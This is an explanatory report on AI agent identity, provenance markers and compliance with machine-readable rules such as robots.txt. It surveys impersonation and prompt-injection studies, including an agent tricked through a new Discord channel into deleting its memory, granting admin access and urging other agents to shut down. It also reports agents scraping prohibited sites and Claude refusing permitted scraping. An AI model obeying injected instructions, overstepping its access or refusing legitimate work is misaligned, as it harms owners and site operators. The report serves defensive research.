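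Agents also can't tell from the text alone which of two nearly identical cards is genuine. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find one real card among ten altered copies. The models failed about 82% of the time on average, only slightly better than the roughly 91% expected from random guessing. Grok 4 did best, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were highly vulnerable.

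Newer models would probably notice more small discrepancies, but a perfect copy has none. To tell such a copy from the original, an agent needs something the copier can't reproduce, such as a signature from a key the agent already trusts. Li and colleagues likewise call for verifiable cards and for registries that vouch for an agent's identity.

The benchmark also included agents whose cards were genuine but left out some of what the agent could do. The system around them, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the A2A project's own sample code, never detected the omissions in any trial. Adding one such agent also reduced the system's score on ordinary tasks, for example from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare. The system probably failed every time because the sample code seems to have had no way to compare an agent's behaviour with its card. A commercial system could add one. The other four kinds of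 attack in the benchmark, which involve overloading agents or passing them unsafe links and files, also succeeded every time.

The problem extends beyond A2A. When Li and colleagues repeated the look-alike test with the Agent Network Protocol, the models failed 98% of the time.

*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compared A2A with CORAL, which ties identity to blockchain wallets, and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which had merged into A2A in August 2025. The comparison assumed that attackers could falsify the descriptions agents use to find one another. The researchers tested CORAL and ACP but judged A2A from earlier papers, so the three can't be ranked fairly from their results.

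ACP let developers decide whether to require signatures, and in tests of looser set-ups, attackers could tamper with messages and extract data. CORAL had a stronger design, but its public software did not properly check who was connecting and what they were allowed to do. Like ACP, A2A makes signing optional, so a client that accepts unsigned cards gets no benefit from signatures.

Turning on every option wouldn't be enough either. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to convert the A2A 1.0 specification into a formal map of 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for harmful sequences that the rules allow. It found eleven weaknesses, even assuming that everyone obeys the specification and uses all its optional safeguards, including signed cards. One is that the protocol provides no way to verify any of the skills an operator claims in a card. Another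 is that conversations have no protected owner, so one client might be able to interfere with another's.

Lotfi and colleagues analysed the A2A specification rather than products, which may have extra protections. They reported the two most serious weaknesses to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes.

### A false owner in a new channel

An agent also has to recognise the people it works for. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents their own email accounts, storage and access to Discord, a chat service. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks looking for ways to make them misbehave.

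One agent, Ash, ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher asked Ash for private information, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same Discord channel. A Discord account's user ID stays the same when its display name changes. Ash noticed that the ID was the other researcher's and refused again.

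The researcher then opened a new private channel under the false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation from that channel and accepted the researcher as its owner, judging mainly by the display name and tone. It followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings, change its name and give the researcher administrative access.

One case shows that a working agent can make this mistake, but not how common it is. Several researchers had already tried to impersonate the owner and failed. In the new channel, Ash had neither its earlier suspicions nor a known ID to compare, so the case can't fully separate these two possible causes. The same method worked again after the two weeks, when a researcher used it to make Ash email its contacts a false accusation about someone.

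Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's user ID in the agent's permanent instructions so the agent can check it in any channel. This is a sensible fix for Discord, but it wouldn't work on services without a fixed, verifiable ID. Agent Cards also need such an ID, since their `name` field is only a display name.

An agent can correctly identify the sender of a message and still receive an attacker's instructions. In a separate case, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to follow rules stored in a document that the researcher could edit. After the researcher added new rules, Ash tried to make other agents shut down. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked.

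### Delegated authority

Suppose the garage's agent asks a parts supplier's agent for the price of a door panel. The customer allowed the insurer to use the photograph for the claim, and the insurer allowed the garage to see it for an estimate. The supplier needs only the car's model and part number. At each step, the permission should stay the same or become narrower, and the supplier should be able to trace it back to someone entitled to give it.

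As of April 2026, no production-ready standard could do this, according to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons, works well for a single step, in which a person approves one program's access to one service. Some newer versions of its access tokens name both the user and the agent acting for that user. But no widely used format could record a longer chain. Services also lacked a shared vocabulary for permissions, so a program couldn't reliably tell whether "view claim" was broader or narrower than "read photographs".

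In A2A, each pair of agents checks identity separately. Lotfi and colleagues found that the protocol doesn't pass the original client's identity down the chain. The supplier can confirm that the garage's agent is calling, but not that the insurer started the task. A dishonest agent in the middle could collect credentials meant for others, because the next agent can't tell who the dishonest agent is acting for. Ghumare therefore recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, through a separate channel, so that the agents in between can't read them. Web Bot Auth doesn't yet cover delegation either.

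Many organisations still have a more basic problem than longer chains. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are secret codes that work for anyone who has them. If five agents use one key, the service's records can't show which of them deleted a file.

### What standards still don't connect

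Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of identity that people often confuse:

| Kind | What it identifies | Typical record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model | A model card, or a hash of the model's weights |
| Agent | A particular set-up of instructions, tools and permissions | An Agent Card |
| Workload | One running copy of the software | A short-lived certificate |
| Delegated | What a person or organisation has allowed the agent to do | An access token |

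Workload identity is the most mature way for agents to identify one another. Before issuing a certificate, software can check which program is running and on which machine. But the certificate doesn't show which instructions the agent has received or what it will do next. Otsuka and colleagues describe this as authenticating the container and not the content.

No common standard links the four. An Agent Card has no standard field for the model, and its `provider` field is optional and unverified. The card describes the agent in general, so it can't show who authorised a particular task. The lack of a model field matters because some models are far better than others at recognising weak sources, as the citation experiment showed. An insurer whose agent relies on another company's agent can't tell from the card whether that agent uses one of the better models, or whether the operator has recently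 replaced the model.

Otsuka and colleagues describe one proposal that would put a hash of the model and its software version into the agent's identity document. Changing either would invalidate the identity, so a quiet replacement would be visible, though operators would presumably need to renew the document with every update. The hash couldn't reveal whether someone had manipulated the agent's reasoning through the text it read.

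The conclusion that engineering alone can't close the gaps in agent identity seems too pessimistic about delegation. Developing a format for chains of permission and a shared vocabulary is the kind of work standards bodies do, and an IETF draft already proposes credentials that link an agent to its owner. The draft was at an early stage in April, when its security section still read "TODO Security".

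An agent's credentials may not predict its future behaviour, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If an insurer's agent sent a garage a photograph to get a repair estimate, better credentials would help the agent establish that it had reached the garage and that the garage was entitled to see the photograph. The agent would need other evidence, such as a price from a second garage, to find out whether the estimate was fair.

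## Do agents obey machine-readable rules?

A website that knows who runs an agent still can't be sure the agent will follow the site's rules. Unlike most AI labels, these rules have always been written for machines, so they are a good test of whether agents obey an unenforced marker.

The most common of these markers is the robots.txt file. In July 2025, 94% of nearly 13 million websites had one with at least one rule in it, according to *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (2025). The garage's file might look like this:

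```
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /customer-photos/
```

Each group of lines applies to the bots named at its top, and the Allow and Disallow lines determine which pages those bots may fetch (IETF, *AI Preference Attachment*, 2025). The asterisk covers every bot without its own group. Here the garage asks ClaudeBot, which collects training data for Anthropic, to stay off the whole site, and all other bots to stay out of one folder.

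A bot can fetch the folder anyway. To stop it, the garage would need access control. *AIPREF update* contrasts this with robots.txt because access control can block a visitor outright. However, Anthropic warns that blocking its bots' IP addresses may also prevent them from reading robots.txt, so the opt-out may not work properly.

### Does robots.txt apply when a person asks for the page?

The robots.txt format dates from 1994, and the current standard defines its rules for crawlers. Chen and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't mention pages that software fetches at a person's request.

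When a driver asks an AI assistant for a garage's opening hours, the assistant is arguably doing the work of a browser, and browsers don't consult robots.txt. A draft submitted to the IETF warns that treating such signals as a form of control could harm readers, including people with disabilities, who rely on accessing and transforming information. If the assistant refused to open the page, a blind driver would lose access to information that a sighted driver could still read in a browser. But the assistant gives the page to a program, and the driver may never visit the site. Chen and colleagues think this arguably brings the visit under robots.txt.

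AI companies have taken different positions:

| Company | Program that fetches pages for users | Stated policy on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Follows it |
| Mistral | MistralAI-User | Lets sites use it to control these visits |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | The rules "may not apply" |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | "Generally ignores" the rules |
| xAI | Not named | None |

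Anthropic makes no exception to robots.txt for visits that a user requests, and Mistral gives sites a name to use in robots.txt for such visits. OpenAI offers robots.txt controls for GPTBot, which collects training data, and for OAI-SearchBot, which gathers pages for ChatGPT's search results. It treats ChatGPT-User differently because a person starts each visit. Perplexity gives the same reason in documentation quoted by *AI Crawler bots (Claude, ChatGPT, Google)* (2025). PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI's documentation used to list ChatGPT-User among the bots that a site could control through robots.txt. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's documentation doesn't address whether robots.txt applies to user-requested visits.

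OpenAI's reason is less convincing because the company also reuses the page to answer customers other than the one who asked, which is closer to what a search engine does.

### An opt-out that covers only training

In late October 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support for a new robots.txt signal that lets a site refuse AI training by every crawler at once. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that all four have committed to adopting it by 2027. A robots.txt group normally starts with the name of a bot. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* (Kelley) proposes starting it with a purpose instead, so that many existing crawlers could read the rule straight away. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper thinks adoption by the four largest search and AI companies could make it the standard in practice.

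The signal should help publishers tired of adding every new crawler to a list. It does nothing about agents that fetch pages for users, because a company can keep a page out of its training data and still send an agent to read it. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* therefore has a misleading subheading, which suggests that the signal "could soon stop scraping". Cooper reports that the IETF group working on such preferences has mostly agreed on definitions of training and search. Its members are still arguing about a category for how AI systems use pages after training, such as when they answer a question.

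### What the fetchers did

Chen and colleagues logged every request to their two test sites, one behind Cloudflare's network and the other reached directly, to see what the companies' fetchers requested. Each question to an AI service included a web address tagged for that service, so the researchers could recognise its fetcher even when it identified itself as an ordinary browser.

Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt just before its first page and kept its copy for about an hour before requesting the file again. Of its page requests, 99.9% came within an hour of a request for the file. ChatGPT-User never requested it. The researchers didn't see a request from xAI either, but this evidence is weaker because they couldn't tag the address of robots.txt itself, and so couldn't distinguish requests by xAI's browser-like fetcher from anyone else's. Of the ten consumer apps they also tried,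 one clearly requested the file before its first page, five didn't, and four gave no clear result.

Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI don't honour robots.txt. Their test couldn't detect a violation, because both sites' robots.txt files allowed all visitors. But a fetcher that doesn't read robots.txt can't follow it unless it gets a copy from another of the company's crawlers, and OpenAI's stated policy gives no reason to think ChatGPT-User gets one.

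The study also covered instructions that web servers send in their replies. A busy server can send a Retry-After header, which specifies how long a visitor should wait before trying again. When the test sites set this to ten seconds, no service waited and then retried. OpenAI retried too early after one type of error, xAI sent several requests at once as usual, and Anthropic gave up. Giving up puts no extra load on the site, so it seems harsh to count it as ignoring the header. When a page redirected visitors in an endless loop, OpenAI followed one or two redirects, Anthropic nine or ten, and xAI between 57 and 77.

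A Cache-Control header sets whether and for how long software may reuse a copy of a page. Chen and colleagues tested 19 settings of the header. Whatever the setting, OpenAI reused every page for about half an hour, and xAI reused every page for the full 80 minutes of the test. Anthropic also ignored the header until mid-October 2026. From 17 October, its fetcher downloaded test pages marked "no-store" again for every question, but it still reused pages marked "private", which a cache shared between users isn't supposed to keep. Publishers therefore can't rely on this header to get a corrected page to agents sooner.

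All this behaviour seems to come from the companies' software rather than from the models. When the researchers reworded their prompts, no fetcher changed what it did. In another test, Claude passed a slightly unusual web address to Anthropic's fetch tool exactly as written, and the tool rejected it. Training can affect whether a model requests a page, but not what the fetcher does next. A company can change the fetcher with a software update, as Anthropic presumably did for no-store pages.

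### What models do when the choice is theirs

*SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested the model's part of the decision. It gave six AI agents a simple fetching tool and asked them to scrape (automatically copy) the home pages of 1,895 popular websites. Of these, 1,626 prohibited scraping in their robots.txt file or their terms of service, and 269 didn't. Each agent received eight versions of each request, for about 91,000 attempts in all. An agent complied if it fetched no ordinary page from a site that prohibited scraping.

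The table shows how often the agents complied under four of the eight versions:

| Agent | Plain request | Links to the rules | Text of the rules and a strong legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
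| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |

Putting the text of the rules in the prompt made the biggest difference. For Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, the text raised compliance above 70% without a warning or an instruction to comply. The text barely affected Qwen, which complied 2.9% of the time.

Checking the rules had much less effect. When the prompt included links, GPT-5.2 opened the robots.txt file every time and the terms of service 82.8% of the time, but complied at only 14.2% of the sites. Imperial and colleagues sampled 1,260 violations to find out why agents went ahead, and found that the agents had given a reason in 535. In about 70% of those, the agent had found no ban in robots.txt and disregarded the terms of service. In another 18.5%, it had misread the terms as allowing scraping. Agents dismissed the terms as not legally binding in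 fewer than 1%. Most of the explained violations were therefore mistakes about the rules rather than open defiance, though models' explanations can be unreliable, as the experiments on authorship and source labels showed.

These reasons also show that the benchmark tests more than compliance with robots.txt. At 1,024 of the 1,626 sites, only the terms of service prohibited scraping, so an agent that read robots.txt and then scraped the site followed the machine-readable rule but broke the terms. The benchmark also counts a robots.txt file as a ban if it names an AI crawler such as ClaudeBot. As the format is ordinarily read, a rule for ClaudeBot doesn't apply to other bots, and the agents in this test used the name AcademicResearchBot.

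Even so, the agents can't have been following robots.txt in response to the plain request. Five of the six complied at fewer than 5% of the prohibited sites, or about 81. Even if an agent had complied at 81 sites, all of them among the 602 whose robots.txt file counted as a ban, it would still have fetched pages from the other 521, or about 87% of the 602.

Agents can also go wrong by refusing permitted tasks. Imperial and colleagues report that Claude refused to scrape 98.5% of the sites that didn't prohibit it. That figure comes from the prompt telling agents to ignore the rules, and Claude seems to have reacted to the wording of the request without considering the individual sites. Its 99.7% compliance under the same prompt is therefore poor evidence that it respects rules. To tell whether a reader is responding to a site's rules, it helps to compare refusals at both kinds of site:

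| Reader and request | Refused where scraping was prohibited | Refused where it wasn't | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, told to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude, given the text of the rules | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 |
| Gemini, given the text of the rules | 75.2% | 1.5% | 73.7 |
| People, plain request | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 |
| People, strong legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19.3 |

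The figures for people come from 180 participants, who each decided whether to press a "scrape" button for 15 websites. Given the plain request, they were far more cautious than the agents, but much of this was general caution, since they also refused many of the permitted sites. When shown the text, Claude and Gemini were much better than people at telling permitted sites from prohibited ones. The comparison is rough, because the button only displayed a saved copy of the page and the participants had little reason to want it.

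Imperial and colleagues suggest that AI companies could be required to improve compliance, for example by putting the rules in the model's standing instructions. Users would then not have to paste in legal documents, but the text would have to come from a reliable source. When the prompt contained both the text of the rules and the links, Claude opened the live robots.txt file in only 1.6% of attempts, compared with 100% when it had only the links. A false or outdated copy would therefore probably go unnoticed.

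The six models are no longer current, and each agent attempted each task once. But the results for Claude show that compliance can depend on which part of the system applies the rules. Anthropic's fetcher checked robots.txt before nearly every page, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, using the researchers' tool, scraped almost every prohibited site when given the plain request. A developer who connects Claude to a different fetching tool loses Anthropic's check, which is one argument for training models to follow such rules themselves.

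### Rules for what an agent does on a page

A robots.txt file covers which pages a bot may fetch, but agents also click buttons and fill in forms. The garage might be happy for an agent to look at free appointments, yet want a person to approve a booking. In January 2026 a group of researchers proposed a file for such rules, called agent-permissions.json. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, describe how a site would publish it at a standard address, much as it publishes robots.txt. Part of the garage's file might look like this:

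```json
{
  "resource_rules": [{
    "verb": "click_element",
    "selector": "#book-repair",
    "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
  }],
  "action_guidelines": [{
    "directive": "MUST NOT",
    "description": "Book more than one repair for the same car."
  }]
}
```

The resource rule allows an agent to click the "Book repair" button if a person confirms. `selector` identifies the button in the page's code. `verb` gives the type of action, because a site may want to let agents read something but not click it. Other modifiers can set limits, such as ten clicks an hour. The action guideline covers behaviour that a site can't tie to one button. The file can also point agents to an API, which Marro and colleagues consider nearly always better than operating the web page.

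Software can enforce the resource rules without relying on the model. Most agents control a browser through a separate program, which can check the file before each click and block any click the file forbids. Marro and colleagues have written a software library for this. The guidelines go into the model's prompt, so they work only if the model follows them. The results from *SCRAPEBENCH* suggest that compliance would vary a great deal between models, since Claude and Gemini followed written rules far more often than Qwen.

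A hostile site could also use the guidelines for prompt injection, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted. An agent would then have to follow reasonable requests from an untrusted file while ignoring manipulative ones. "Book only one repair" is easy to accept, but "always book the premium service" might be a genuine condition or an attempt to make the customer pay more. Resource rules carry less of this risk because they have a fixed format and can only allow, forbid or limit an action.

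Nothing in the proposal forces an agent to read the file. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that "permission manifests cannot align incentives on their own". They say the big search engines have consistently followed robots.txt because their interests were close enough to the websites', while scrapers that wanted as much data as possible often ignored it. They expect the new file to suit shops, booking services and other sites that gain when an agent completes a task. It would be less suited to sites that depend on advertising, since even a well-behaved agent could cost them money.

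The main reward for agent developers who follow a site's rules would be fewer blocks and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. A site can offer that reward only if it can recognise their agents, and signed requests would make that easier. Even then, the file would help only when the site wants some agents to visit. In a dispute like Amazon's with Perplexity, a file that simply barred Perplexity's assistant would give the company no new reason to obey.

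## Should agents respect markers, verify them, or leave the checking to software?

Either the model or the software around it can apply a website's rules, and developers have the same choice for every other marker an agent encounters. Suppose the insurer's customer uploads her photograph of the dented door with the note "Taken on my phone on 3 October, unedited." The insurer could choose one of three policies for handling the note.

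| Policy | What happens to the note | Who decides what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | The agent takes it as true | The model |
| Verification | The agent calls a validator to see whether a signed record supports it | The model, once it has the result |
| Software control | The insurer's system checks every upload and controls what reaches the agent | A program |

An agent that verifies a marker still relies on software, because a model can't check a signature itself, but the model chooses whether to run the check and what to do if it fails. If the checking is left to software, the check always runs, and the program can withhold the note, attach a plain statement of the result, or block an automatic payment.

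### What Anthropic and OpenAI train for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Claude takes instructions from its "principals", who are Anthropic, the operator (usually a business that builds a product on Claude) and the user. Everything else it reads, including documents, search results and tool outputs, is a "conversational input", and Claude should treat any instructions in it as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should consider the fact that they are there, but act on what its principals want. Claude should treat output the same way when it comes back from subagents, which are copies of Claude that it has assigned parts of a larger task.

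Claude also has to judge how much to trust these inputs. Askell and colleagues want it to be sceptical of unreliable websites, but think it can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault. A C2PA validator would presumably count as such a tool. But these passages don't mention provenance records, watermarks or AI labels, so Claude has to decide for itself how much to trust a valid signature from an unknown signer.

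The constitution also distinguishes between unverified messages that loosen Claude's limits and ones that tighten them. Suppose a user's message includes text that claims to come from the operator. If the text would unlock something Claude doesn't do by default, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's authority. If the text asks Claude not to swear, Claude can comply, because it would follow that request from a user anyway.

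OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026. Its core is a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version with its predecessor and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three sources of risk. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports a new section on how models should use memories, earlier chats and context from tools.

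*On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a rule from the first version of the Spec, from 2024. By default, models had to assume that quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs contained untrusted data, and had to treat any instructions in them as information. A validator's report is a tool output, so the rule would have made it untrusted data, just like a caption that somebody typed.

These rules deal mainly with commands, but most transparency signals aren't commands. The label "AI made this picture" contains no instruction, so a rule against obeying instructions doesn't help an agent decide whether to believe it. A robots.txt file is closer to a command, but it comes from a website, which isn't one of Claude's principals. Askell and colleagues describe a role in which Claude should consider the site's request but isn't bound by it. If a user wants the garage's prices and the garage uses its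 file to ask agents to stay away, Claude has to use its judgement.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) and Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), both published in spring, give advice on protecting agents from prompt injection, but neither mentions provenance markers. Both companies acknowledge that training falls short of their published aims. One of several reasons OpenAI gives is that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

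### Taking a marker at face value

Respecting a marker takes almost no work. The agent needs no key, detector or trust list, so it can use unsigned labels. Respect also supports conventions that would fail if every reader demanded proof or enforcement. A line in robots.txt, for example, works only because visitors follow it. If enough agents ignore the garage's file, the garage will have to block visitors, and it will probably block some honest agents too.

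The main objection to having agents respect markers is that it rewards forgery. If agents give more weight to text marked "human", a content farm can gain that weight by typing the word. Claims of permission can be forged in the same way. In an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, an email stated that the user's assistant had "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles. OpenAI reports that in testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. The email also imitated routine office business, so the test can't show how much the false authorisation contributed.

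Someone who thinks agents should respect markers could reply that agents should accept a marker without checking only when it gives them reason to be more cautious. This would extend Anthropic's rule about instructions in unverified messages to labels. The insurer's agent would accept "edited with AI" but check "unedited", because few customers have a reason to lie in a way that makes the insurer trust them less.

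The weakness of this extension is that wrongly doubting a real photograph can cost a customer her payout, whereas little is lost if Claude obeys an unverified request not to swear that turns out to be fake. The reversal attacks that Young and colleagues describe include making genuine pictures look synthetic. Askell and colleagues themselves warn that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". If a label lowers an agent's trust in a photograph, it is better to ask the customer for the original file than to refuse her claim.

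Training a model to respect markers could also affect its behaviour more broadly. Askell and colleagues believe that teaching Claude even a narrow behaviour often changes its broader understanding of who it is. In their example, a rule to always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, even when this doesn't help the person, might teach Claude that it cares more about protecting itself than about meeting people's needs. A model trained to defer to markers might similarly learn to defer in general, or to refuse whenever a request sounds improper. Claude Opus 4.6 did something like this in *SCRAPEBENCH*, where it refused both permitted and prohibited sites when told to ignore the rules.

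### Checking first

Verification makes forgery harder, because typing "unedited" is much easier than obtaining a trusted signature.

A check still can't show that the signer was right. Alpay and Alpay (2026) give a short proof in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, a study of AI systems that draw on someone's diary and messages. The proof compares two worlds with the same keys, signed statement and checking program. The statement is true in one world, but in the other the signer made a mistake. The program receives identical inputs in both, so it can't give the right answer in each. A better program wouldn't help, because the evidence that separates the two worlds isn't in the file. A signed record that leaves out an AI edit has the same problem, even if every statement in it is true.

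Checking also takes time, especially when the agent has to ask a person. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations, and finds that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. But when a task involves dozens of actions, users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can instead show its whole plan for approval at the start. That works well for actions Claude can foresee, but it is less useful for markers, because a plan can't list the suspicious labels on pages the agent hasn't opened.

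The more serious harm is to honest people who can't sign. The customer may have an old phone, or her messaging app may have stripped the record. The insurer could treat her photograph as unverified rather than false, as the Web Bot Auth draft recommends for requests that a site can't check. This is fairer to her, but it also lets a forger send an unsigned picture. Verification therefore protects the insurer only to the extent that it penalizes customers for missing signatures, including honest customers who can't sign.

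An agent can reduce this trade-off by accepting other evidence, such as a track record, which models used sensibly in Guan's forecasting experiment. For example, an insurer can place some trust in a garage that signs nothing if its estimates have matched its final bills for years. But the insurer has to know it is dealing with the same garage each time, so an unsigned source needs a stable identity for its record to count.

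### Should AI decisions require authenticated images?

Ibrahim argues for strict verification, with "authenticated inputs for all decisions of consequence", especially when AI makes the decision. The requirement would create a large market for Ibrahim's employer, Truepic, but the argument should still be judged on its merits.

Labels on AI-generated pictures don't catch forgers who use a model that adds no label, or who remove a model's safeguards with free software. Ibrahim also doubts that AI will become good enough to spot fakes unaided. Many misleading pictures involve no AI, only an ordinary edit or a false date or place, and Ibrahim thinks AI can't reliably detect those. Software that authenticates a picture as the camera takes it avoids both problems, because it marks the real pictures and doesn't need forgers to cooperate.

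Ibrahim cites a report by the data company Verisk, in which 99% of insurers had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents but only 32% felt very confident about detecting deepfakes. These figures show that the problem is widespread and that insurers are worried, but they don't measure the share of claims that are fraudulent, which an insurer would need to know before deciding how many honest customers it is willing to inconvenience.

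That number could be large, because most photographs without records may well be real, as in the earlier example with invented figures. Ibrahim acknowledges that authentication will take time to become ubiquitous and is not "a silver bullet". These concessions support preferring authenticated pictures but are hard to reconcile with requiring them for every important decision.

Requiring authenticated images makes the most sense in a single channel, such as an insurer's own signing app, and the least sense for evidence from strangers. Ibrahim, who served as an American diplomat in Syria, hoped that authenticated images could help hold war criminals accountable. But a system that accepted only authenticated images would reject pictures from witnesses who lack provenance tools, a group that Young and colleagues worry about.

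The case for requiring authentication is stronger when an AI system is deciding whether to harm someone than when it is deciding whether to believe them. A military system without an authenticated picture of its target can hold back and leave the decision to people, which seems far better than firing because of a fake one. If an aid agency's system did the same with an unauthenticated photograph of a destroyed house, the family that lived there might go without help.

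A company could also narrow the requirement to decisions that no person reviews. The customer with the old phone would then wait longer but keep her claim. This depends on having enough reviewers. Ibrahim cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 27% of organisations expected AI to make decisions mostly without human intervention by 2028.

### Letting software decide

The best argument for software control comes from security. OpenAI notes that developers often put an "AI firewall" in front of an agent to separate malicious text from ordinary text. These filters usually miss well-developed attacks, because spotting a manipulative email is about as hard as spotting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context to do it. OpenAI therefore advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage.

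Its model is a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, and some lies will work. The company trains its staff, but its payment system also caps what each customer can receive, however convincing the story. An insurer could treat its claims agent the same way. The agent would read the note, the photograph and the validator's report, and the payment system would refuse automatic payments above a set amount unless the photograph had a trusted record.

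OpenAI analyses such risks by looking for a "source" and a "sink". A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as a web page, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending data to a stranger. An attack needs both, and an agent that browses the web can't avoid untrusted sources, so the practical place for a control is often the sink. OpenAI's Safe Url feature, for example, is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends a broader version, in which application code compares every tool call with what the user has authorised.

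Training is still useful. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse, and that Safe Url is a backup for the rest. But a developer who relies on training alone can't easily find out how much protection it gives. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that there was no rigorous, standardised way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection, and that nobody independently verified companies' own tests.

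Software can also control what the model reads. Alpay and Alpay work out when this gives a guarantee. Suppose the agent's answer depends on nothing except these inputs:

```
answer = F(policy, question, admitted records, random choices)
```

The policy is the owner's set of rules, and the admitted records are the ones a program has let through. Changing an excluded record, however persuasive the new wording, doesn't change any of the inputs to F, so the probability of each possible answer stays the same.

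The guarantee fails if the excluded text affects the model by another route, such as when it influences which other records a search tool selects, or when the developer trained the model on it. In the insurer's case, the program could withhold the note "unedited", but the model would still read the word if the customer repeated it in her email.

A program can also keep repetition from looking like agreement if each record lists the records it came from. Alpay and Alpay trace every record back to its origins, so five summaries of one diary entry still have a single origin. A rule that uses only the origins gives the same result however many copies someone adds. Many models in *LaunderBench* failed to do this tracing. However, tracing works only if the links are complete, and even separate origins can share a mistake.

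### Labels compared with withholding

Alpay and Alpay also ran a small experiment in October 2026 on the difference between labelling a record and withholding it. They wrote 32 cases set in invented groups, such as a community choir. Each case had an original record and a yes-or-no question that the record answered, such as one about who had made a remark or whether someone had permitted a disclosure. They then added up to five copies of an AI assistant's summary that contradicted the record and asked the model to use the summary's conclusion.

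The model received this material in three forms. The first ran all the text together, the second labelled each item with its type and source record, and in the third, a program had removed everything labelled as an assistant's summary. The instructions always gave priority to original statements and event records. The model answered each question twice, with the "yes" and "no" options in opposite orders, for a total of 64 answers.

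| Correct answers out of 64 | No false summary | One copy | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text run together | 37 | 36 | 28 |
| Source labels | 45 | 34 | 32 |
| Summaries removed by a program | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The labels helped when there was no false summary, but a single copy of one eliminated the benefit. With five copies, the model did no better than guessing.

The drop from 45 to 32 understates how badly the labels failed, because the model's answer often depended on the order of the options. With labels and no false summary, reversing the options changed its answer in 19 of the 32 cases. Each of those cases adds one correct answer to the total, whether or not the model understood the question. The other 26 correct answers came from the remaining 13 cases, which the model got right in both orders. By the same arithmetic, it got only four cases right in both orders after the researchers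 added five false summaries.

The bottom row stays at 45 only because removing the summaries left the model with identical prompts. The model still got 19 of the 64 wrong, because filtering doesn't help it understand what remains. The program also had perfect labels, and every summary it removed was false. In real use, an attacker could mislabel a summary, and some summaries would correct mistakes in the original.

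The experiment's biggest limitation is its model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about half a billion parameters. That is tiny by current standards, and the model is unsuitable for handling insurance claims. Larger models can make good use of labels that state a conclusion, as they did in *LaunderBench*'s handoff test. The labels in Alpay and Alpay's test named only the type and origin of each record, so the model had to work out what followed. The experiment is a good reason to test whether an agent uses its labels, but it is weak evidence of how today's agents would perform.

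### What a program can't settle

Software control works only for questions that a program can decide, and a claim about a dented door raises several that it can't.

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Has the file changed since someone signed it? | A validator |
| Is the signer on the insurer's trust list? | A validator |
| Is the claim small enough to pay automatically? | The insurer's payment system |
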